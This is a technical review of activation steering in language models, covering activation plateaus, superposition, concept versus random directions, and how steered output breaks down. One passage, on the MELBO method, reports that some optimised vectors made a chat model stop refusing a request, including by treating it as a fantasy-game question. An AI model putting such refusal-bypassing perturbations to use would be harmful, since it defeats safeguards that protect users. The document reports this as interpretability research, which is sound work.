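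Both explanations could be partly right. A network could have a separate stable region for each of many familiar kinds of activation, with sensitive, unfamiliar territory in between. Moving between the activations of two real prompts cannot easily distinguish the explanations, because the midpoint is both unfamiliar and on the way to a different prediction. The path also ends at a real activation, so the output always ends up sensible. A steering sweep has no such endpoint, and an activation pushed past the edge of its plateau may not reach another plateau.

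## Whether concept directions leave a plateau sooner than other directions

If the edge of a plateau is specific to a concept, an activation should reach it after a shorter move along that concept's direction than along a matched random direction. If the edge only marks how far an activation can move before the later layers respond, direction should matter much less. Concept directions tend to leave the plateau sooner, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which random directions researchers compare them with, and the effect is small in the best-controlled comparison.

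### Interference and error correction

The idea that concept directions are special comes from the superposition hypothesis. Language models seem to represent far more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions. The hypothesis is that each feature (a property the network tracks) has its own direction, and that these directions overlap slightly. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

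The overlaps cause interference. Suppose an activation **h** is a sum of features with strengths *c*ᵢ and directions **f**ᵢ of length 1. A later layer that reads feature *j* by projecting **h** onto its direction obtains

$$\mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = c_j + \sum_{i \neq j} c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, leaving a total of about 10/64, or 0.16, in either direction. An absent feature then gives a reading of roughly 0.16 or −0.16 instead of 0.

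An error of this size is harmless if a layer only has to distinguish 0 from 1. It matters more when the network computes new features from these readings, because the errors then carry over from layer to layer. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain, Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing in superposition therefore needs error correction, which suppresses small readings and passes on large ones.

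A threshold in each hidden unit could explain why concept directions leave a plateau sooner. Suppose readings below 0.5 have no effect on the units' output. A push along one feature's direction then takes effect when its length reaches about 0.5. A random push of that length adds only about 0.008 to a typical feature's reading, so it would have to be 64 times as long to bring that feature to the threshold. By chance, it would bring a few of the model's many thousands of features to the threshold at a much shorter length. The output should therefore stay nearly constant for small pushes in any direction and change first along feature directions.

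A network without superposition could show the same pattern. Small pushes will have little effect on a network that behaves correctly on ordinary text and tolerates small variations in its input. If the network also reads information along particular directions, pushes along those directions will have more effect than others. A gap between concept directions and random ones is therefore weak evidence for error correction in superposition, though the gap would still matter for steering thresholds.

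### Optimised vectors and their intermediate size

Some of the earliest evidence came from a search for sensitive directions. Mack and Turner published a method in 2024 called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". It needs no examples of the behaviour. A researcher fixes a length *R* and uses gradient descent to find the vector of that length which, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer the most. In its simplest form, for one prompt, the problem is

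$$\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\| = R} \; \sum_t \|\mathbf{z}_t(\mathbf{v}) - \mathbf{z}_t(\mathbf{0})\|^2,$$

where **z**ₜ(**v**) is the later activation at token position *t* when the researcher adds **v**.

For most prompts, Mack and Turner found an intermediate vector length that gave fluent and clearly different answers. Nothing in this formula favours fluent text, so there might have been no useful range between small vectors that did nothing and large ones that produced gibberish. In one test, they optimised 32 vectors on a single request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors changed only the wording of the refusal, but four changed the answer itself. Two of those four made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game.

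Adding random vectors of the same length as the optimised ones usually only reworded the original answer, and Mack and Turner had the impression that no random vector, whatever its length, gave meaningfully new text. But most of the 32 optimised vectors also only reworded the answer. The optimised vectors were also chosen for their large effect on later layers, so they would have a larger effect than random vectors even in a network with no plateaus.

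*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a short student project, repeated the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with different vector lengths *R*. The most interesting behaviour appeared at an *R* of about 0.7 to 0.75, where some answers had already broken down. Coherence, as rated by a judge model, began to fall after 0.55, and the text was mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. Varying *R* differs from a usual strength sweep because each new *R* requires a new optimisation, which can give a vector with a different direction.

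A commenter on Mack and Turner's work asked whether *R* should be just large enough to leave an activation plateau. A plateau would also explain why the directions they found to change the later layer most under an infinitesimally small push did nothing interesting at any length. On a plateau, the response to tiny pushes need not indicate which directions matter beyond the edge. Nobody in that exchange measured where the plateau ended, so the suggestion remained untested.

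### Pushing toward another real activation

Heimersheim and Mendel tested the role of direction in their second GPT-2 Small experiment. They pushed real activations either toward the activation from an unrelated passage of text or toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and compared the two.

The direction toward another real activation served as a makeshift feature direction. If each activation contains a limited number of active features, the difference between two activations should involve only a few hundred features. A random push spreads over nearly all the features, so it should need to go further before any one of them crosses its threshold. In the examples, pushes toward real activations did change the output sooner than random pushes, both along a straight line and when the activation rotated at constant length. Heimersheim and Mendel also recorded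 the distance or angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5. By that measure, the two groups looked less distinct than they had in the individual curves.

Giglemiani and colleagues later ran 1,000 pushes of each kind on the same model and recorded where the last layer's response rose most steeply. The distances below are their step counts multiplied by 0.5 units per step.

| Target of the push | Mean distance at steepest rise | Standard deviation |
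|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Synthetic activation, with matched angles between SAE latents | 21.7 | 6.4 |
| Synthetic activation, without matched angles | 24.8 | 6.6 |
| Random vector with matched covariance | 26.2 | 5.1 |

On average, the random pushes had to go 28 percent further than the real ones to reach their steepest rise. The two groups overlap a good deal, though. If both are roughly normally distributed, the random push reaches its steepest rise at a shorter distance than the real one in about 22 percent of random-real pairs.

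As targets for a push, the angle-matched synthetic activations did nearly as well as real ones, but in the same study they lacked the wide plateaus that surround real activations. A vector can therefore be a good target without being a stable place to start from. Part of the gap between the two synthetic kinds arose because the ones without matched angles lay further from the starting point. The gap narrowed when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to that distance.

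### Why the covariance of random directions matters

In Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments, isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point any way in the space, had too little effect to serve as a fair baseline.

Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose nearly all the variation in a 768-dimensional residual stream, the width of GPT-2 Small's, lies in 50 dimensions. An isotropic random direction has about 50/768 of its squared length in those dimensions, or roughly a quarter of its length. Steering along it must therefore go about four times as far to move the activation the same distance within those dimensions as steering along a direction that lies wholly inside them.

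A steering vector made from real activations will lie mostly in the dimensions that vary, so it could beat an isotropic random vector by a factor of four without representing any concept. Matching the random vectors' covariance to that of real activations removes this advantage, because the random vectors then vary in the same dimensions and to the same degree. This matches only variances and correlations, so real activations may still differ from the random ones in other ways that affect the model.

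### A flaw in the early comparison

Lee (2024) pointed out a problem that remained after matching the covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel had built their directions by subtracting the starting activation from the target, so moving along such a direction adds some of the target and removes some of the starting activation. If the two activations are perpendicular and equally long, the direction is 45 degrees from the reverse of the starting activation, and half of the push's squared length goes into shrinking that activation.

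Lee and Heimersheim replaced these directions with mixtures, in which the activation being perturbed plays no part. A "real mixture" is the difference between two other real activations, and a "cov-random mixture" is its random counterpart. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* justifies using a difference with the usual linear picture of activations,

$$\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_1) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_2)\right]\mathbf{d}_i,$$

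where *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and **d**ᵢ is its direction. Any constant offset that all activations share cancels out, leaving only features. Some of them have negative strengths, which may mean little to the model, since a feature is normally either absent or present.

On average, directions that included the negative of the original activation changed the output more than those that did not. After this result, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its findings about sensitive directions. He thought the baseline effects might largely explain the gap between real and random pushes.

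The flaw may not explain the whole gap, because both kinds of push subtracted the same starting activation. To favour one kind, the subtracted activation would have to make up a larger share of that push or interact differently with the rest of it. The flaw should not affect the rotation experiments, because rotating an activation at constant length uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to the activation, and subtracting the activation leaves that part unchanged. It is more likely to have affected the straight-line results, including those of Giglemiani and colleagues.

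Gurnee had earlier found that replacing activations with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions affected the output more than random errors of the same size did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the effect of the reconstruction errors was no longer abnormally large compared with the improved baseline. Latents from sparser SAEs, which use fewer active latents per token, had more influence on the output. Latents from "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, had no more influence than ordinary ones. The result of comparing SAE latents with random directions can therefore depend on how the SAE was trained.

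### Comparing directions with their own mixtures

Difference-of-means vectors are a more direct test, because a researcher knows in advance which concept each is meant to represent. *Finding Features in Transformers* used three, for switching from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell, and from male to female. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, all three produced a much stronger response than SAE latents or random directions, which needed far larger pushes.

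Such a comparison shows that the model is sensitive to the concept vectors but not why. The vectors might lie in a part of the activation space where the model responds strongly to a push in any direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared each concept direction with mixtures of itself and another concept direction. If the whole region is sensitive, a push halfway between wealth and gender should have as much effect as an equally large push along either. If the model instead responds to wealth and gender separately, the halfway push should have to be larger to have the same effect, because only part of it counts toward each concept.

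They ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of directions, they took the last-token activations of 30 five-token web texts after layer 2 and rotated them without changing their length. They measured the response as how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, and used the median over the 30 texts to find the plateau-breaking angle.

To form the mixtures, they first removed each direction's component along the activation and made the remainders perpendicular to each other. A mixing angle φ then set the proportions, with the first direction alone at 0 degrees, an even mixture at 45 degrees, and the second alone at 90 degrees.

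Their model of the response is

$$R(\mathbf{u}) = F\left(w_1\,|\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{u}|^p + w_2\,|\mathbf{d}_2 \cdot \mathbf{u}|^p\right),$$

where **u** is the displacement, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how sensitive the model is to each direction, and *F* turns the sum into a response. The exponent *p*, which is not a probability here, determines how the two parts of a mixture combine. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, the breaking angle θ of a mixture satisfies

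$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

This is the equation of a superellipse. When each axis is measured in units of its own threshold, the boundary at *p* = 2 is a circle, so a mixture of the two directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. Above 2, the boundary bulges outward between the axes, so a mixture has to be pushed further. As *p* approaches infinity, the boundary approaches a square, and a mixture leaves the plateau only when the push along one of the two directions reaches that direction's threshold.

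Dividing by each direction's own threshold makes the test informative, because a direction cannot get a high *p* merely by being sensitive. For the same reason, *p* measures only whether concept directions beat their own mixtures, not whether they beat random directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also had a mathematical reason for choosing 2 as the dividing line. At *p* = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which can have no more independent sensitive directions than the residual stream has dimensions, but superposition requires more features than dimensions. A quadratic response also makes some mixtures of highly sensitive directions more sensitive than the weakest feature, so the features cannot all be more sensitive than every mixture.

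### Six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features and three that should not be. The possible features were 33 difference-of-means vectors, the 33 most active SAE latents, and MELBO vectors. The difference-of-means vectors covered ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and 14 concepts such as honesty, refusal and tense.

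The controls were isotropic random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and "random-difference" directions. Each random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired web-text activations. It is the strictest of the three controls because it has the same form as a difference-of-means vector and its covariance comes from real activations, but its pairs share no concept. The match is still imperfect because the concept vectors came from purpose-written pairs of prompts rather than web text.

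The researchers kept only pairs of concept vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two directions perpendicular distorts them if they overlap much. This left 318 of the 528 possible pairs.

The last column of the table converts each mean *p* into the extra distance that an even mixture must go. If both directions have the same threshold θ₁, setting φ to 45 degrees in the superellipse equation gives

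$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\theta_1} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

| Kind of direction | Mean *p* | 95% interval for the mean | Median *p* | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO vectors | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
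| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The difference-of-means vectors and SAE latents are clearly separate from the controls. The evidence that MELBO vectors differ from the controls is weaker, because their interval begins at 2.01 and includes the mean of every control.

Even for the difference-of-means vectors, the effect is small in practice, and the measured boundaries are much closer to a circle than to a square. If each of two concept directions breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an even mixture with *p* = 2.42 breaks it at about 21.3 degrees. With fully independent thresholds (*p* at infinity), the mixture would break it at 28.9 degrees, 41 percent further than 20 degrees on the sine scale.

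An ordinary strength sweep would miss a difference of 6 percent. In Cao and colleagues' sweep, for example, the step from α = 2 to α = 2.5 increased the strength by 25 percent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could detect the effect because they measured many points on each boundary and averaged over hundreds of pairs. In a typical fit, the measured points were less than 2 percent away from the curve on average, which is small but not negligible beside a bulge of 6 percent.

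### Wealth, gender and the steered text

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B as their illustrative pair, which has a *p* of 2.40. For this pair, they also compared each concept direction on its own with isotropic random directions. At every angle, each concept direction had more effect than the random baseline on at least 63 percent of the 30 texts, and the median difference was significantly above zero. The concept directions were therefore more sensitive overall, but at some angles the random baseline could have had at least as much effect on as many as 11 texts.

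They also steered the model with these directions to see whether mixtures produced sensible text, using the prompt "The other day I met someone who". Without steering, the model described a man interested in moving to Austin, Texas. With a 30-degree rotation toward poverty, it described someone too poor to buy food. With a 20-degree rotation toward the female side of the gender direction, it described a person with striking earrings and then mentioned an engagement ring. With a 30-degree rotation toward a combination of the two, it described a homeless woman who slept on the street.

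These samples suggest that a mixture of two concept directions can bring out both concepts in fluent text. They are single examples at selected angles and do not show where each behaviour began or what happened at larger angles. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a direction can steer a model in an interpretable way without being one of its features.

### Other models and rotated directions

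The result for difference-of-means vectors held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5 families. It also held when the researchers perturbed later layers, measured the response elsewhere, added vectors instead of rotating, or doubled or halved the threshold. Activations from English and Chinese encyclopedia articles and from code gave similar results. The mean *p* stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. The SAE latents came only from Gemma-2-9B.

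KL divergence starts out flat even in a linear model, so the shape of a single KL curve is weak evidence of a plateau. One of these checks addresses this problem, which affected earlier plateau experiments. The exponent *p* depends on where several curves cross the same level, so a change of measure that affects all the curves alike should not alter it. In the tests, *p* stayed above 2 with KL divergence, cosine distance and ordinary distance.

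Another test gradually rotated 40 pairs of concept directions toward random ones, using four sets of random targets for each pair. The median *p* fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The higher *p* therefore seems to be tied to the concept directions themselves, or to something close to them. If it had come from the fitting procedure, it should have survived the rotation.

### A toy network with known features

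Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a small network, based on a design by Vaintrob, where they are known. The network receives an input in which two of several thousand features are on, with random noise added to every feature, and has to restore the clean input. It has only 1,024 hidden units for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so it must work in superposition. Its hidden units use the cube of the tanh function, which suppresses small inputs and saturates for large ones. They drew the weights at random instead of training them by gradient descent, and tuned only a few overall settings, including the scale of the input and the output.

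For the true feature directions, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell toward 2 as the directions turned toward random ones. In one example with 8,192 features, pushes along single features left the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, those along an even mixture at 4.70, and those along random directions at 5.93.

The random pushes went only about 1.4 times as far as the single-feature pushes, much less than the factor of 64 in the threshold argument for a typical feature. That argument treats features one at a time, while the experiment measures the total change in the output, which can include small effects on thousands of features. Even a network built around error correction may therefore show only a modest gap between feature directions and random ones, so the modest gaps in language models are not strong evidence against the theory.

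The toy network also shows that a plateau can break well beyond the point at which a feature normally turns on. An active feature in the clean input has a strength of 1, but the plateau broke at more than four times that. The threshold was half the largest response to one feature direction over pushes of up to 25 units, and the network was already responding below it. In a language model, the plateau-breaking angle may likewise lie well beyond the point where the model first responds to the concept.

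In the toy network, *p* dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones, an error of 37 degrees. Difference-of-means vectors are probably imperfect too, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard their exponents for language models as a likely lower bound on those of the true features. This assumes that language models behave like the toy network in this respect. The researchers put little weight on the toy network's exact values because it has only two layers, features that are either on or off, and an unusual activation function.

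### Other readings of a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that learned robustness, or a pull back toward ordinary activations, could produce plateaus without error correction. But general robustness alone would not explain the exponent, because it gives no reason for mixtures of concept directions to be less effective than the directions themselves.

A high exponent *p* does not show that a direction is a feature either, so it cannot confirm that a steering vector represents the intended concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had hoped to find features automatically by searching for directions that maximise *p*, since measuring it requires no labelled examples. Their early attempts found directions with a high *p* that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that a *p* above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

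A later test also raised doubts about the "necessary" half. Ferreira da Silva applied the method to directions from the J-lens, a technique from an Anthropic paper that gives each token its own direction. He and Heimersheim used 100 pairs of Chinese tokens at layer 36 of the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. By their criterion, difference-of-means vectors counted as features but the J-lens directions did not. The J-lens had looked useful in other work, so Ferreira da Silva lowered his confidence in both the J-lens and his own method.

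The English tokens were harder to test because their J-lens directions overlapped so much that only one pair met the usual cosine similarity limit of 0.1, and the researchers had to raise it to 0.25. The exponent is therefore hard to measure for closely related concepts, such as two emotions or two forms of dishonesty, which steering researchers often want to tell apart.

*In search of natural features* uses a score for how strongly a model amplifies or corrects a given signal. Like the exponent, this score is based on the assumption that a model protects the information it uses more than other information.

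### From the plateau's edge to the steered answer

These measurements all concern changes in later layers or in next-token probabilities. A steering threshold is the strength at which the generated text changes, which may differ from the strength at which those quantities change. Ferreira da Silva compares the two in one case, steering Qwen3 from English toward Mandarin. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80 percent after a rotation of about 20 degrees, close to the angle at which the response in the later layers peaked. The text began to change at roughly the angle where that response first rose above zero.

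Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since the text cannot change unless the later layers do. The match between the peaks is more informative, because the later layers could have changed a lot without producing Mandarin. Ferreira da Silva adds that how well steering works depends on the input and the concept, and language is a favourable case, as it was for Finlayson and colleagues' basins. The comparison also lacks a matched random control. A random direction that reached the same response in the later layers at a slightly larger angle might produce fluent English, another language or nonsense, and the exponent *p* does not predict which.

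## Breakdown when steered activations leave the normal range

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a transformer's output stops depending on its prompt once the steering coefficient is high enough, whether the added vector represents a concept or is random. Any strength sweep reaches this point if it continues far enough, but output usually becomes incoherent at much lower strengths, where the direction of the added vector matters as well as its size.

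### Why the prompt stops mattering

Suppose a researcher adds α**v** to an activation **h** at some layer. The later blocks add their own outputs, so after the last layer the residual stream is

$$\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{R}(\alpha),$$

where **R**(α) is the sum of those outputs. Because each block normalises its input, its output cannot exceed a fixed limit, however large α becomes. Of the three terms, only α**v** keeps growing.

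The model normalises this sum once more before it computes the logits. A common form of normalisation divides a vector **x** by its length and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

$$N(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|} \odot \mathbf{g},$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and **g** holds the constants. Dividing **x** by a positive number doesn't change *N*(**x**), so for positive α

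$$N(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{R}(\alpha)) = N\!\left(\mathbf{v} + \frac{\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{R}(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right) \to N(\mathbf{v}).$$

The logits therefore approach **W***N*(**v**), where **W** is the output matrix. For large negative α they approach the same values with the opposite sign. The only condition is that **v** is not zero at the positions where the researcher adds it. (With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, the entries of **v** must not all be equal.)

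The result no longer depends on the prompt or the later blocks. The model converts **v** directly into next-token probabilities, which are the same at every steered position. If the researcher also steers the generated tokens, greedy decoding repeats one token forever, and random sampling draws every token from the same probabilities, regardless of what came before. This would account for much of the repetition at the highest strengths in a sweep.

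The most probable tokens at high steering strength depend on the steering vector **v**. At α = 200, the top ten for Taimeskhanov and colleagues' sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable", and the top ten for their medical vector included "cardiovascular" and "neurological". A random vector should give an arbitrary list. A judge that accepts any related word can therefore rate a concept as fully present in text that has completely collapsed.

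Normalisation reduces the prompt's contribution to the logits slowly as the push grows. If **v** is perpendicular to **h** and the later blocks add nothing, it multiplies that contribution by 1/√(1 + η²), where η is the relative size of the push. At η = 0.75, the top of Wang and colleagues' sweep of GPT-4o, 80 percent of the contribution remains. At η = 0.01, the largest push that preserved Qwen2.5-7B's multiplication accuracy in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, 99.995 percent remains. The contribution falls to a tenth only when η reaches about 10. Normalisation alone is therefore too weak to explain failures at ordinary strengths, and most of the damage must come from the changes that **v** makes to the logits or from the later blocks' response to an unusual input.

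### How the cost grows from zero

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated how steering affects cross-entropy on ordinary text. In their simplified model, where logits depend linearly on the activation, the increase near α = 0 is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j(M).$$

Here π*ⱼ* is the share of the data with context *j*. *M*(*z*) is the rate at which steering raises the logit of token *z*, and Var*ⱼ*(*M*) is the variance of that rate over the unsteered model's next-token distribution in context *j*.

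The formula has no term proportional to α because the model is perfectly trained, so its cross-entropy is already at its minimum, where a smooth curve has zero slope. The formula contains a variance because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Steering raises cross-entropy to the extent that it shifts the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

Average degradation therefore starts with the first nonzero α, although a push a tenth as large causes only about a hundredth as much. The target's log-odds increase in proportion to α when the push is small. A weak push thus changes the model's preference with very little degradation, which is a reason to expect some working window for any vector that affects the target at all. The window can still be too narrow to use if the behaviour starts out very rare, because it then takes a large α for the behaviour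 to show up in samples, and degradation may already be high at that strength.

The earlier example of a joy vector, with its two tokens "happy" and "ecstatic", shows both effects. In one context, the exact cost under this model is

$$\log\!\left(\sum_z p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}\right) - \alpha \sum_z p(z)\,M(z),$$

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of token *z* before steering. The last column below gives the factor by which perplexity rises. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so it is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

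| α | Probability of a joy token | Added cross-entropy | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.011 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.094 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 97% | 3.5 | 33 |

The formula is smooth, and the example has no plateau and no normal range to leave, but a reader looking at the last column would still place a breakdown threshold between 3 and 5. The degradation also soon exceeds the quadratic approximation, which gives only 0.02 at α = 4.

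Much of this increase in cross-entropy on ordinary text comes from the intended effect of steering rather than from incoherence. A model steered to produce only joyful words will predict ordinary web pages badly even if its own text is fluent. Cross-entropy doesn't separate this effect from damage to the model, so it can't replace a coherence rating.

In the simplified model, the loss keeps rising with steering strength, eventually almost linearly. In a real transformer it has to level off, because the logits approach fixed values. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss on web text, the curve was U-shaped around zero in all their models and flattened at large strengths.

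Coherence ratings can change much more suddenly than cross-entropy, as they did in Cao and colleagues' sweep. The two results are compatible because cross-entropy is averaged over single tokens, while a judge rates whole answers. If the judge overlooks one or two errors in an answer, a small rise in the error rate per token won't lower its ratings until most long answers contain several errors.

### Distance from ordinary activations

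Xu and colleagues attribute breakdown to the distance between a steered activation and the activations the model normally produces. They assume that for text the model handles well, activations at each layer lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface of the kind Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggested as a cause of plateaus. They also assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from this surface.

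They call the average reliability at steering factor *m* the validity decay, *D*(*m*), and for positive *m* they give it the form

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}.$$

For positive *m*, *m*₊ is the point along the line where validity is highest, *L*₊ describes how far steering can go before validity falls much, and *p*₊ describes how steeply it then falls. Negative *m* has its own three constants because models often respond more readily in one direction than the other.

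The preference log-odds are (*am* + β)*D*(*m*) + *b*, where *D*(*m*) is validity. The utility log-odds, based on the total probability of each pair of answers, are β′*D*(*m*) + *b*′. Steering therefore affects preference through both a steady gain and a loss of validity, but it affects utility only through the loss of validity.

The formulas fitted well for steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, was 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. These values are less impressive than they look because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants to fit one smooth curve.

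A harder test applied constants fitted on training data to new questions. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The R² of the preference curves ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, except for one difference-of-means vector at −0.14, which is worse than always predicting the average. For direct changes to the model's weights, some R² values were far below zero, and the lowest was −12.03.

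Xu and colleagues inferred *D*(*m*) from the same curves it is supposed to explain, and did not measure any activation's distance from the manifold. A good fit therefore shows that the curves have a certain shape, but not that distance from normal activations causes that shape.

Normalisation can produce the same shape without any manifold. Suppose a researcher steers just before the final normalisation, with **v** perpendicular to **h**. The log-odds between two tokens are then

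$$\frac{\beta + am}{\sqrt{1 + m^2/L}}, \qquad L = \left(\frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)^2,$$

where β is their value before steering and *a* is the initial slope. This is Xu and colleagues' preference formula with *p*₊ = ½ and with *m*₊ and *b* equal to zero. If **v** isn't perpendicular to **h**, only the constants change. The log-odds rise almost in a straight line at first and then level off at *a*√*L*, much like the measured preference curves. Xu and colleagues steered at earlier layers and scored whole answers, so normalisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, but their fits cannot rule it out.

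Their utility score is also limited because it measures the probability of only two particular answers, so it falls if the model switches to a third answer that is just as good. Utility sometimes rose slightly under weak steering, which conflicts with their assumption that validity falls as soon as steering begins. They suggest this happens because unsteered activations may not lie exactly on the manifold. The constant *m*₊ lets the formula account for this, but the data don't confirm the explanation.

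### Turning and stretching an activation

Adding a steering vector to an activation both rotates and lengthens it, and either change could take the activation out of the normal range. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and steered at every token position, three quarters of the way through the network.

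They first trained linear probes to recognise each concept, to find out where the concepts were represented. For one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe reached 92.5 percent accuracy on the original activations and 92.4 percent after they scaled all activations to the same length. A probe given only the length reached 53.4 percent, close to chance. The other models and datasets gave similar results, so almost all the information about these concepts is in an activation's direction rather than its length.

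Aparin and Gaintseva then compared two ways of steering to the same direction. They describe the target by a concept score γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the concept direction. Spherical steering rotates each activation until it reaches γ and keeps its length constant. Matched addition adds just enough of the concept vector to reach the same γ and lets the length grow. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept direction, matched addition multiplies its length by

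$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}},$$

or 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. The last of these corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees.

At low γ, the two methods performed about equally well. At high γ, keeping the length fixed led to much higher perplexity on encyclopedia articles and lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The effect on the target concept was similar on average, though it varied more between models.

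A further experiment rotated activations to a fixed γ and multiplied their length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At γ = 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. A multiplier of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that γ, so the best length may lie above the tested range.

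At these strengths, the harm from additive steering comes from turning the activations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering fails because it makes them too long. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length of generated tokens' activations has a standard deviation of about 12.5 percent of the mean. Stretching a typical activation by 20 percent therefore puts its length 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, yet the model predicts text better when activations are both turned and stretched than when they are turned by the same angle and kept at normal length.

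Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length limits how much information an activation can hold, so if the concept takes up a large share of a fixed length, less remains for the rest of the context. Another explanation is that a longer activation dilutes any bad response by the later blocks to an unusual direction. The next block normalises the length away, so it gives the same output under both methods. The methods can differ only in how much that output changes the residual stream, and it changes a longer vector less. At extreme lengths this becomes a problem, because the later blocks eventually have no influence.

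Neither explanation fully accounts for one of their results. When they added the same vector to every token's activation, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference to perplexity. Rotating every activation through the same angle, which also preserves length, was much more damaging at high strengths. The first token of the prompt may be responsible, though none of their experiments isolates it. In the Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be far longer than the others, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other.

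At high γ, perplexity rose more in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones. This is consistent with the conjecture that larger models break down sooner, though a single model is weak evidence.

### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

If activations lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line from one ordinary activation to another will leave that surface. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, illustrates this in an interactive demonstration that moves a model's activation from Monday to Friday along either a straight path or a curved one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind the demonstration.

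They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one per day, form a ring in calendar order. The straight path is a line between two of these averages, while the curved path follows a smooth curve fitted through all seven. At each of 50 points along a path, they replaced the model's activation with that point and recorded the next-token probabilities, averaged over 16 questions.

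On the curved path, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens together were sometimes more probable than any single day. The two paths differed in a similar way for months, letters and ages.

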